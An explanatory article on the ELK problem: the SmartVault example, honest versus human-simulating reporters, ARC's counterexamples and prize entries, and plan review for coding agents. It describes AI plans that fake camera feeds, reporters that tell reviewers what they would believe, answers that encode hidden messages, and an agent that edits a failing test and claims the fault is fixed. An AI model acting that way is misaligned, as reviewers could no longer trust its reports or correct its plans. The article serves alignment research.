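# Reviewing AI plans as a problem of eliciting latent knowledge

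## The tampered vault: a plan that looks right on camera

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its computation but that the people questioning it cannot observe. The problem is to find a way to train an AI system to report this information honestly when asked. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its name and its standard example, a vault with a camera that may not show what is in the room. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical alignment research, published the paper in December 2021.

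The problem arises in practice wherever people review an AI system's plans before it acts. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a plan mode that blocks file edits until the user approves a plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a coding agent that also drafts a plan for approval before it edits anything. The reviewer is the person or group who approves or rejects the plan. The plan summary is the account of the plan and its expected consequences that the reviewer uses to decide.

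A reviewer can check the summary of a small program change against the code. This gets harder as systems improve, because a system that plans well can predict consequences that the reviewer cannot. Approval then depends on the system's own account, and the reviewer may have no way to tell whether the system is reporting what it expects to happen or what the reviewer would believe.

### How the SmartVault chooses a plan

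The standard example is a thought experiment about the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond. It has many sensors and many actuators. The actuators are devices, such as doors and traps, that act on what happens inside, and used in the right combination they can stop very sophisticated robberies. The owners can watch the room through a camera but do not know how to operate all the actuators, so they build an AI to do it.

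The system is built around a learned model called the predictor. It takes the camera's video so far and a sequence of actions the vault could take, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault takes those actions. People watch some of these predicted videos and score them as good if the diamond is on its pedestal and bad if the pedestal is empty. Since people can watch only so many videos, the designers train another model to predict the score a person would give. A planner then searches through possible action sequences, gets a predicted video and a score for each, and carries out the one that scores best.

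Christiano and colleagues suggest picturing the search as brute force, with the vault taking all its actions at once and then observing the result. A realistic system would alternate between acting and planning, and would use other learned models to guide its search. They think the same problem would arise for those models, so they leave this complication out.

Nobody in this arrangement needs to know how to stop a robber. Some of the plans the search finds are simple, such as closing a door at the right moment, and a person can follow them from start to finish. Others combine so many operations that no person can say why they work, but the owners can still judge them by their forecast videos. The design is attractive because it lets the vault use defences that its owners could never have thought of.

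Some robotics systems follow a similar pattern. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of models that predict the results of a robot's actions, describes designs in which one mechanism proposes possible behaviours, the model predicts what each would lead to, and a score ranks them. In one of these, STORM, a generative video model simulates how each candidate would look and what reward it would earn, and a lookahead search refines the plan.

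How much of a plan a person can check depends on the system's design. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) contrasts systems such as UniPi, which generate a video of the plan that people can easily inspect, with V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM, which score candidate actions without producing images. Prediction takes less compute without images, but a reviewer has less to inspect than the SmartVault's owners, who can at least watch the camera footage.

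### A plan that fakes the feed

The predictor forecasts the camera's video, and people score that video without seeing the diamond itself. Suppose one plan traps the robber in a side room, so the diamond stays on its pedestal. Another plan lets the robber walk out with the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post that retells the example, uses a photograph taped to the camera. Swapping the diamond for a fake would also work. If the picture or fake is convincing enough, both forecasts end with the same image of a diamond on a pedestal, and people give them the same score.

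The planner therefore has no reason to prefer the plan that guards the diamond, and may even have a reason to prefer the one that tampers with the camera. A real defence can fail if a robber does something unexpected, and an accurate forecast would reflect that risk, but a camera with a photograph in front of it keeps showing a diamond whatever the robber does. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that when a vault AI learns from ratings, manipulating the image always earns good feedback, so training pushes the AI further towards manipulation. The AI need not be hostile for this to happen, because the search selects plans by score and the score does not distinguish the two.

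The predictor's correct forecast of the video makes this a problem about knowledge rather than an ordinary measurement problem. In the plan with the photograph, the robber takes the diamond, but the camera still shows it. A predictor that ignored the photograph would wrongly forecast an empty pedestal. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor's computation has to represent the fact that the camera no longer shows the room. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the predictor in some sense "knows" about the tampering, although nothing in the video reveals it.

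"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not formally define knowledge. It lists signs that together make it hard to dispute that a model knows something. The question is about something concrete in the world, and its right and wrong answers are very different. The model can predict how people use the words in the question. Some feature of the model's computation improves its forecasts because it tracks the fact in question. A robber who swaps the diamond for a fake gives a clear case, because "Is the diamond still in the room?" has a plain answer and the model's forecast depends on the swap.

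The argument that the predictor has hidden knowledge is stronger for the tampering than for the fate of the diamond. Once a predictor knows that the camera will show a photograph for the next hour, it can forecast the rest of the video without knowing where the diamond goes. This matters little to the owners, because if they learn that the camera will stop showing the room, they can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works. The argument also assumes that the predictor is accurate. If it forecast a diamond on screen because it had overlooked the robber, it would have no hidden knowledge to report.

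### Why more cameras do not settle it

The owners could install more cameras, use them to monitor one another, and ask the people who score the videos to look harder. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to set up many independent sensors, but they do not want to rely on them. Whether the sensors are enough depends on how sophisticated the plans become, and ARC wants training methods that work in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues also dislike that the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system, while that system kept searching for plans that get past the sensors.

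Sending a person to look does not solve the problem. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats a human inspector who visits the vault and writes a report as one more sensor. In its worst case, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself.

Other researchers have proposed more elaborate versions of the idea, and the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how each could fail. In one version, people see the readings from some sensors that the predictor is never asked to forecast. A capable system might notice these sensors anyway, or infer from its owners' past behaviour where they are likely to be. In another version, the owners run experiments afterwards, for example by building an X-ray machine under a second AI's guidance to check the room. The instruments may also have been tampered with, and an AI that proposes experiments may propose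 one that itself involves tampering. In an extreme case, many tiny machines replace the objects in the room with copies that respond correctly to almost any test. If someone breaks an egg, the machines produce the sound of the shell and then the yolk.

These are claims about what could happen. The post explicitly does not estimate how likely any of the failures is, and it says the proposals may work in practice. The argument is therefore a reason to want something that would still work after a plan had defeated the cameras, though it gives no reason to leave a second camera out of present systems.

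Another option is not to build systems that choose incomprehensible plans based on their predicted results. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would avoid the risk, but they worry that such systems may be very effective, which would give someone a strong incentive to deploy them.

### The reporter

If the owners could instead ask the predictor "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an honest answer, they could reject every plan for which the answer was no. For this purpose, Christiano and colleagues add a second output part, or head, to the predictor's neural network. The original head produces the forecast video. The new head, called the reporter, uses the same internal computation to answer questions.

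The reporter must be trained on data from people who are sure of the answers. They cannot label the cases that matter most, where a clever plan would fool them, so they use easier ones. A weak AI operates the vault, and people can follow everything it does from the video and the actions. Sometimes it tampers with a sensor, but so clumsily that everyone can see it. The reporter learns to give the right answers in these cases, and its trainers hope it will keep doing so when the plans become too complicated for people to judge.

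Christiano and colleagues find this hope plausible at first sight because the predictor has already worked out what is going on, and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer a question. But another kind of reporter fits the same training data. To describe both kinds precisely, they assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets.

A Bayes net, or Bayesian network, is a diagram of what depends on what, with probabilities attached. Each node in the diagram stands for something that can take different values, such as whether a robber has entered or what the camera shows. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node also has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Inference means fixing the nodes whose values are known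 and calculating the probabilities of the other nodes' values.

An invented example shows how inference can mislead someone. Suppose the owners think the diamond has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a robbery. If it is there, the camera shows it. If it is gone, they allow one chance in a thousand that the camera shows it anyway. When they see a diamond on the screen, they calculate the probability that it is there as 0.9 divided by (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.001), or about 99.99 per cent. Their reasoning is correct given what they know, but they do not know that the plan included a photograph. If they did, they would realise that the picture on the screen is no evidence of whether the diamond is there.

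In the SmartVault, the predictor has a Bayes net with many nodes. Some may represent things familiar to people, such as whether the diamond is in the room, while others may represent unfamiliar details, such as the voltage on a particular wire. The predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and the actions, then infers the rest, including the second part of the video, which is its forecast. The human has a different net. A person who labels training data sees both parts of the video and the actions, infers everything else from these, and answers questions from the result.

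### Two reporters with the same training answers

One possible reporter is the direct translator. It computes the value of each node in the human's net from whichever nodes in the predictor's net represent the same thing. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the human thinks of the diamond as being "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every position in space that records what is there. The direct translator goes through the positions, finds the diamond, and sets the human's node to match. If the predictor has the diamond in the robber's pack, the reporter gives that answer, whatever the camera shows.

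The other is the human simulator. The only things it takes from the predictor are the first part of the video, the actions, and the forecast of the second part. It feeds these into a copy of the human's net to work out what a person would conclude, and gives that conclusion as its answer. For the plan with the photograph, the forecast shows a diamond, so a person who saw it would believe the diamond was safe, and the human simulator answers yes.

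The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the training data. When the weak AI lets a robber carry the diamond past the camera, the direct translator reports the theft because the predictor represents it, and the human simulator reports it because a person watching would see it. When the weak AI holds a crooked picture in front of the lens, a person would notice, and both reporters again give the same answer. Gradient descent adjusts the network step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. Both reporters have the same loss, so the labels don't push gradient descent towards one over the other.

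Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If a person wrongly marks the diamond as safe in even one training case, the simulator reproduces the mistake and matches the label, while the translator answers correctly and is penalised. Christiano and colleagues observe that, since people produced the labels by watching videos, simulating those people is in a sense the correct way to predict the labels. With perfect labels, the two score equally well. Training may still favour one of them for reasons unrelated to the labels, so Astral Codex Ten's comparison of the outcome to a coin flip goes further than anyone has shown.

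Extra sensors do not distinguish a model that reports what it knows from a human simulator either. The Alignment Research Center points out that if people consult reserve cameras before they answer, a human simulator can predict those cameras' readings too and infer what people would conclude from the whole set. This need not take much more computation than simulating people who have one camera.

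A natural objection is that neural networks do not reason with Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues agree that real models will be messier. But they want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so a single coherent case in which a method fails is enough to rule it out. They also doubt that messiness would make an honest reporter easier to train. Their reply is fair for someone who wants a guarantee, but it leaves open how often the failure would occur in systems that people actually train.

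*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes a small version of the vault for experiments. A grid contains a robot, some rocks, a diamond on a pressure plate and two cameras that report only colour. After 200 time steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. The robot can trap the robber, or it can fool the sensors by putting something diamond-coloured in front of each camera and something of the right weight on the plate. A model learns to predict the sensor readings, and the task is to distinguish plans that trap the robber from plans that fool the sensors. ARC expected this to be relatively easy, because there is little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn than the direct translator in such a small world.

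Training may favour simulating a person over translating directly when the predictor's concepts differ so much from human ones that translation is harder. This difference is called an ontology mismatch. Christiano and colleagues examined ways to steer training towards the direct translator and found a possible failure for each.

Even a perfect direct translator can give false answers. It honestly reports what the predictor believes, so its answers are only as truthful as those beliefs are accurate.

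### From the vault to ordinary plan review

In plan review, the reviewer takes the place of the people who score the videos. Some part of the coding agent, or whatever system drafted the plan, acts as the planner and the predictor. It considers possible actions and has some expectation of where each will lead. The plan summary takes the place of both the forecast video and the reporter's answers.

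Suppose an agent is asked to repair a program that fails one of its tests, and it writes in its summary, "After this change all tests pass, and the fault is gone." The claim about the tests is like the forecast video, since it describes what the reviewer will observe. The claim about the fault is like an answer from the reporter, since it describes what will be the case. The agent could make the tests pass by correcting the fault or by altering the failing test so that it passes regardless, and a reviewer who runs the tests afterwards would see them pass either way. The summary works like a direct translator if the claim about the fault expresses what the agent expects its change to do, and like a human simulator if the agent has learned to write whatever a reviewer would conclude from passing tests.

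Unlike in the SmartVault, the same network in a language model usually drafts the plan and describes it, and there may be no separable part that forecasts consequences. The reviewer can also often read the plan itself, and a plan for a small coding task leaves much less room for a hidden consequence than the SmartVault does. Sometimes the reviewer is another model. Anthropic describes an auto mode in Claude Code in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. This is the default mode on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions.

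Summaries of AI plans resemble the vault case in how their training data arises. Developers can reward a summary for accuracy only when someone can find out whether it is accurate. Otherwise, they can reward it only for seeming accurate to the people or programs that grade it.

### Three ways a summary can mislead

When a reviewer relies on a summary and approves a bad plan, the mistake can have quite different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

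Sometimes the planner does not know that its plan will fail, so its summary honestly says the plan should work. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) formalizes this problem for planners that rely on generated video. A world model takes a scene and an action and generates a video that should match what would really be seen. The planner uses these videos to pick an action. Its regret is the expected value of the best available action minus that of the action it picks, averaged over scenes. A video can look entirely realistic but show the wrong consequence of an action, leading the planner to pick badly.

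Regret helps distinguish ignorance from concealment. When an action's value is a function of the outcome video, a plan that fakes the feed and produces a perfect-looking video incurs no regret. Better forecasting reduces the errors a planner makes out of ignorance, but by itself it doesn't protect against a plan that only looks successful on camera.

People find even honest errors hard to catch. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 crowdworkers used an assistant built on a language model for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments, in a simulated environment. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. The initial plan was flawed for three of the tasks and sound for the other three. The researchers measured calibrated trust, which is trust that fits the quality of the plan. Group averages ranged from 0.75 to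 0.97 on the sound plans and from 0.03 to 0.27 on the flawed ones. Many participants trusted flawed plans because they looked plausible.

Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust better calibrated overall, even though 104 of the 121 participants who could edit changed at least one plan. Their changes tended to make the sound plans worse. One of the flawed plans combined two actions in a single step, and the assistant then missed one of the transactions. Only about one in eight of the participants who could edit that plan got the right result, compared with none of those who could not.

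These were paid volunteers on small tasks, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. A professional reviewer with more at stake might be more careful. But the flaws in these plans were visible in the text, and a reviewer of the SmartVault's more complicated plans would not be able to find the flaws just by reading.

Sometimes a system's own computation represents the tampering, but the system still answers yes when someone asks whether the diamond is safe. ELK addresses this failure. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a contest announcement from the Alignment Research Center, describes the goal as getting models to answer "straightforward" questions honestly when the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. The answer is a failure whether or not the system intends to deceive. A human simulator needs no such intention, since it only computes what a person would believe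 and reports that.

Sometimes nobody asks the question that would expose a problem. Suppose a plan to free up disk space deletes the only backup of a database. The summary "This will free 400 gigabytes" is true and honest, but it leaves out the backup. An honest reporter would have answered a question about backups correctly, but it might not have raised the subject itself. Christiano and colleagues aim only for what they call narrow elicitation, which means getting honest answers to plain questions whose correct answer would be unambiguous to an informed human. They accept that important things may happen that people have no way of asking about. Deciding which questions a reviewer should ask is therefore a separate problem.

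### An invented example with 10,000 plans

Some invented numbers help show what an honest reporter would contribute. The planner considers 10,000 candidate plans, of which 100 protect the diamond, 20 lose it and fake the camera feed, and 9,880 visibly fail. A reviewer approves any plan that appears to keep the diamond on its pedestal.

| What the plan does | Number of plans | Diamond in the forecast video? | Human simulator's answer to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" | Direct translator's answer |
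|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects the diamond | 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fakes the camera feed | 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Visibly fails | 9,880 | No | No | No |

A reviewer who relies on the video approves 120 plans, and 20 of them lose the diamond. Consulting a human simulator as well doesn't change these decisions, because it gives the answer the reviewer would have reached from the video anyway, though it might make the reviewer unjustifiably more confident. With a direct translator, the reviewer rejects the 20 faked plans and approves the 100 that protect the diamond.

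Before the review, one in 500 plans was faked. The reviewer's test removes only the visible failures, so the ratio of protective to faked plans stays at five to one, and one in six approved plans is faked. That is also the chance of a bad outcome if the planner picks at random among the approved plans. The chance is greater if faked feeds tend to score a little higher because they are less exposed to surprises.

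A second camera can help. If it exposes 15 of the 20 faked plans, 5 bad plans remain among 105 approvals, or one in 21. With today's systems, that reduction could well be worth the cost of a camera. The worry behind the thought experiment is that a stronger planner, searching among more elaborate plans, would find some that defeat both cameras.

The direct translator does not catch every bad plan either. Suppose the predictor is wrong about 5 of the 100 plans it predicts will protect the diamond. The direct translator reports those predictions, so it answers yes for all 100, and 5 of them lose the diamond. Suppose also that 10 of the remaining 95 keep the diamond safe by flooding the building next door. The reviewer asked only about the diamond, so the reviewer approves those too.

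## ARC's attempts to single out the honest reporter

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in every case that people can label with confidence, so ARC looked for a change in training that would favour the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues describe this search as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, specifying how the predictor works inside and how people think about the same events. The builder then describes the reporter they hope to get in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce instead.

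The builder can still argue that the breaker's world is implausible by asking for more detail and finding a contradiction in it. If that works, the breaker has to think of another world; otherwise, the builder needs another training method. ARC hoped to end with either a method that looked sound on paper and was ready for experiments, or a test case where every method anyone could think of failed.

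To win, the breaker needs a clear case of a model giving an answer it knows to be wrong, such as the one with the swapped diamond. A case in which a robber replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years would not count, because the right answer is unclear. The builder's method may use only a little more computation than training the same predictor without an honest reporter, because developers would have a reason to skip a method that needed much more.

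### Why ARC rejects a method after one failure

ARC wants a method that works in the worst case, so the breaker's world does not have to be likely. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, before anyone could find a replacement, and that weaker systems might give little warning. They also think the worst case may be easier to study, because researchers can try many methods on paper in the time it takes to implement one, and can use toy examples in place of messy real systems.

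Real systems may pose an easier problem than the breaker's worlds do. According to Christiano and colleagues, optimists about alignment tend to have one of two hopes. Some expect that training on easy questions, or some other practical method, will produce honest answers to hard ones. Others expect trouble only from superintelligent systems, and hope that weaker AI, trained on tasks that people can check piece by piece, will help solve the problem first. Christiano and colleagues have no experiment that counts against either hope. They find it plausible that AI systems will think in familiar ways, but they don't think anyone knows enough to be confident. In its contest announcement, the Alignment Research Center says that the situations it worries about may or may not come up in practice.

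### Labels from people who know more

If someone who knew more than an ordinary viewer supplied the labels, a reporter that simulated the viewer would get some of them wrong.

In one of ARC's attempts, an operator runs the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what happened. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the same wrong answer, while the direct translator reports the tampering and matches the operator's label.

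The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a much more thorough observer who checks all hundred flaws. This takes no new concepts, since the observer would have understood the trick if the operator had explained it. Perfect reasoning would take too much computation, so the breaker proposes a reporter that reasons as well as it can. If the predictor correctly forecast a normal-looking video, it must have found flaw 9, and this reporter can find it too. If the predictor missed the flaw, the direct translator also gives the wrong answer. In both cases, the direct translator fits the operator's labels no better than this reporter does.

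The two reporters give different answers later, when a stronger planner uses something humans don't know about. For example, it might exploit a physical effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that seem harmless to everyone. People can't discover this with existing human concepts, however carefully they think, so the thorough human simulator still answers that the diamond is safe.

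The builder can try to extend what people know. Several proposals for training AI assistants break hard questions into pieces small enough for a person to judge. In debate, for example, AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such assistants work and honestly report what they discover. People could then learn about the transistor effect, use it to operate the vault, and label the results correctly.

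The breaker replies that science may need more computation than gradient descent to reach the same knowledge. Gradient descent makes whatever adjustments improve the predictor's forecasts, while science changes people's picture of the world in ways they understand. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does, which could take far more computation to train. If fully understanding the predictor takes more computation than the builder's budget allows, the labels will reflect only the understanding that people can reach within that budget, and a reporter can simulate people with exactly that understanding.

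Imitative generalization is an attempt to give people the benefit of gradient descent directly. The method trains a model to predict what forecasts people would make, with AI help, after adopting a given change to the human's Bayes net. It then searches for the change that makes those forecasts most accurate, while penalising changes that people find improbable. People use the improved net to operate the vault and label the results.

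For this to work, the improved net must still represent the diamond. Ideally it would add the behaviour of transistors and leave familiar objects unchanged. But the net that predicts best may contain no nodes for "diamond" or "robber", or it may keep the names and change what they stand for, which people might not notice. This is the most troublesome form of the ontology mismatch. People who adopted such a net could predict the camera's video very accurately and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

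In a common illustration, people think in terms of solid objects while the AI represents the world as atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this useful but unlikely. They worry much more about a messy mismatch, in which the model's internal structures reflect something real but match no concept a person would recognise. They point out that researchers can recognise some of the computation inside large language models, but that much of it is unrecognisable to them.

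People might still be able to understand such a net by studying it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the code of a simulation that contains our world. Working out the code from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching it to everyday objects might take only a few years, and the right match might be obvious once someone found it. However, a training method would need an account of how people recognise the right match, which Christiano and colleagues did not have. Without one, searching for a reporter that fits the net can produce a human simulator again.

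For a plan summary, this means that a better-informed review panel moves the boundary of what a plan can hide without removing it.

### Penalties on complexity and computation

Labels only test a reporter's answers. ARC also considered penalties that depend on how the reporter produces them. Training would then minimise

total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty,

where λ (lambda) is a number that sets how much the penalty counts. With perfect labels, both reporters have the same answer loss, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty. The builder needs a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

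Penalizing complexity looks promising because a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator only needs rules for finding each human concept in the predictor. But those rules can become more complicated as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If someone asks how many people are in a room and the predictor represents the room in terms of physical fields, the direct translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid objects and people. With enough steps like these, simulating a person becomes simpler than translating.

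Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are live, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead. In their example, people see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and explain these counts with objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. The predictor tracks every cell. To find an object, the direct translator has to store its full pattern of cells, and a pattern with twice as many cells takes a description twice as long. The human simulator only needs the rules for how objects behave, and Christiano and colleagues assume that the description of these rules grows more slowly with the size of the objects. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator can be the simpler reporter.

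Penalizing computation time puts the builder in a better position. A human simulator has to reason through the human's whole net to answer even one question, while a direct translator can look the answer up in what the predictor has already computed. Lookups could also take a lot of computation in a net with ten trillion nodes, but the more work the predictor has done, the more the translator saves by reusing it.

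The breaker can defeat this penalty only by assuming that the reasoning needed in training is fairly easy for a human simulator. Extremely hard reasoning, such as recovering the original text of an encrypted message, could defeat a direct translator too, so requiring it would not favour the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever set of training questions that would make direct translation clearly faster, and they left this for further research.

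A reviewer should not take a short or quickly produced plan summary as a sign of honesty, because an accurate account of an unfamiliar plan can take more work to produce than a reassuring one.

### The robber who rigs the camera first

The predictor works out in stages what happens, and forecasts the video last. The human simulator needs that forecast, while the direct translator can use what the predictor worked out earlier about the diamond. This suggests penalizing a reporter for all the computation behind the values it reads, plus the computation it does itself. If its own computation weren't counted, a reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the rest of the calculation.

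This penalty works well when a robber puts up a fake screen, leaves with the diamond, and is long gone by the time the screen rips in view of the camera. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The human simulator has to wait for the rip, because until then it isn't clear whether a viewer will find out.

The breaker in Christiano and colleagues' report changes the order of events. The robber first tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond, and leaves no clue that a person could notice. The robber will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the predictor has worked out the tampering, it can predict that people will not believe the diamond was stolen. Predicting whether the robber takes it may still require much more computation.

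Some invented costs show the effect. Suppose the predictor needs 100 units of computation for its whole forecast.

| Units used | What the predictor has worked out | Which reporter can answer | Is the diamond in the room? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The camera will keep showing a diamond, and viewers will suspect nothing | Early-stopping reporter | Yes |
| 60 | The robber leaves with the diamond | Direct translator | No |
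| 100 | The whole forecast video | Human simulator | Yes |

The direct translator uses less computation than the human simulator, as the builder intended. The breaker's early-stopping reporter uses less than either. It answers "yes" as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond will be in the room or that people will believe it is.

This robbery would not appear in the training data, because nobody could label it correctly. Training could still produce the early-stopping reporter if its rule saves computation in other cases. In the labelled cases, people are right about the diamond, so it is safe whenever they believe it is. Suppose that in one of these cases, 30 units of the predictor's computation are enough to establish that people will believe the diamond is safe, and 40 are enough to establish that it is safe. The early-stopping reporter reaches the right answer 10 units sooner, and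 its answer matches the label. Looking for such shortcuts is worthwhile when the predictor is so large that each further value takes a lot of computation.

The planner could also make the vault itself do the tampering. If this reporter's answers help decide which plans people approve, rigging the camera early may be the only kind of tampering that gets a "yes". A search for approved plans can find it.

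An agent can make the corresponding mistake in ordinary plan review. Once it has worked out that the tests will pass, it reports in its summary that a fault is repaired, before it has worked out whether the fault is gone.

### Checks across predictors and cases

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works well with. A direct translator fits one particular predictor. It might detect a diamond by testing whether the 38th and 187th nodes have equal values, and this test would produce gibberish with a predictor that has different nodes. A human simulator uses only the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way.

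A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by working with only one predictor. Before answering, it checks a few details of the predictor against a stored description. If they don't match, it outputs nonsense. Otherwise it simulates a person. Storing the description would add to a complexity penalty, but the description may be short even if the predictor is enormous. For example, a simulation of physics can apply the same few laws to a vast number of atoms.

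The builder can also compare a reporter's answers across many cases. If two cases have nearly identical actions and video, and the reporter describes tampering only where a person could see it, something is probably wrong. Christiano and colleagues also look for a statistical sign of human simulation.

In ARC's example, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. An innocent-looking feature of the vault's actions, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory, helps to corrupt the camera. When this feature is present, the predictor gives a 49 per cent chance of tampering and a 1 per cent chance that the vault stops the robber, so the camera shows a safe diamond about half the time. People don't know that the feature matters. They give tampering and a successful defence a 1 per cent chance each, so when they see a safe diamond, they consider the two equally likely.

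The human simulator combines the predictor's forecast of the video with the human explanation of it. It reports about a 25 per cent chance of tampering and a 25 per cent chance of a successful defence, splitting a 50 per cent chance equally between them. It almost never reports both together, because either one is enough to explain the picture. If the two events were independent, they would occur together about 6 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625). The direct translator reports 49 per cent and 1 per cent, with both together about 0.5 per cent of the time, as expected for independent events. A penalty on the negative correlation would therefore favour the direct translator.

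The breaker then describes a reporter that starts with the human simulator's answers and adjusts them until the suspicious correlations disappear. This reporter needs to know where people's expectations are wrong, and consulting the full predictor to find out might take more computation than translating honestly. But a model only twice the size of the human's net might find the errors. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human's net, using the smaller model many times still takes little computation by comparison. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive, and that there may be a consistency check that makes honesty much easier than inventing a consistent story.

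Comparing an agent's plan summaries with one another can expose contradictions, but a set of summaries that agree may still be false.

### The 2022 prize contest

ARC invited other people to play the builder in early 2022. In the first round, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals in all and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

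ARC awarded prizes to proposals that it thought overcame every counterexample it had listed so far, so that the breaker had to find a new one. A winning proposal did not necessarily work. Several entries contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

One group of entries that received only honourable mentions rewarded reporters for answers that vary with events in the world. This should penalise a human simulator, whose answers change only when the actions or the video do. A bad reporter can defeat this by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. It picks at random among the stories that a person would find consistent with the video, so its answers vary without depending on what happened.

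The prize category with the most winners rewarded reporters for answers that help another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Random answers would be less useful. But a reporter could pass on information in a code, for example through its choice of words. Some entrants restricted the wording and required the answers to be consistent with each other. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter could still encode information by choosing which consistent story to tell. The video doesn't show the far side of the moon, so answers about it could carry a message. Designers could exclude such irrelevant questions, but where tampering is plausible, the video also doesn't show whether anyone tampered, and the reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code too. A second agent that does better work after reading a plan summary may therefore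 be using information that a human reader cannot see.

Sam Marks won a prize for requiring the reporter's answers to change gradually. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator's answers hardly change between the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from saying that the diamond is gone to saying that it is safe. However, it is hard to define a small change in the world. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its internal state but reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter would also have to change its answer abruptly.

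Abram Demski proposed changing the predictor's internal state just enough to make the reporter give a different answer to one question, then rerunning the later parts of the prediction and having a person judge whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. A bad reporter could pass this test by treating one small part of the predictor's state as a signal. Normally it would simulate a person looking at the video. If someone changed the signal, it would decode the change as a description of an altered story and simulate a person who believed it. The smallest change that altered the answer would then be a change to the signal, and all the other answers would fit the new one.

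Some winners suggested training a series of predictors, each slightly stronger than the last, and changing the reporter as little as possible at each step. The first predictor might be simple enough that direct translation is the easiest way for its reporter to answer. ARC connects this proposal to an optimistic view that it considers common among machine learning researchers. On this view, a system that becomes honest early in training will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it that way.

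This can fail if the predictor acquires a fundamentally different way of modelling the world, such as modelling whole moving objects in the Game of Life instead of single cells. The new model may improve the forecasts only slightly at first, but the direct translator needs a complete translation of it straight away. Adding a human simulator for that part may be easier, and the reporter's honesty would then depend on how the predictor stores a given fact. An agent with a long record of accurate plan summaries could therefore become unreliable on the plans that depend on something it has newly learned to predict.

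Another family of proposals aims to make honesty useful for prediction. The post *ELK Proposal* works through one such design, in which the predictor has to do part of its computation inside a simulated human. An encoder translates the predictor's state into the human's net, the simulated human reasons for a while, and a decoder passes the result back. The hope is that the simulated human helps most when the encoder describes the situation honestly. To stop the encoder from behaving differently when it has to report, training varies when the handover happens and how long the simulated human thinks.

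The design fails if the encoder gives the simulated human views from extra, imaginary cameras. In training, these would show what is going on and help about as much as a direct translation. Later, a plan could fool the imaginary cameras as well as the real one, and the simulated human would believe the diamond was safe. The Alignment Research Center also describes a stranger failure, in which the reporter tells the simulated human about an invented computer in the corner of the room whose output matters a great deal. The simulated human would then work out that output, which might be the calculation the predictor needed, while learning almost nothing about the real room. *ELK Proposal* puts the chance that no simple design avoids all counterexamples at 90 per cent.

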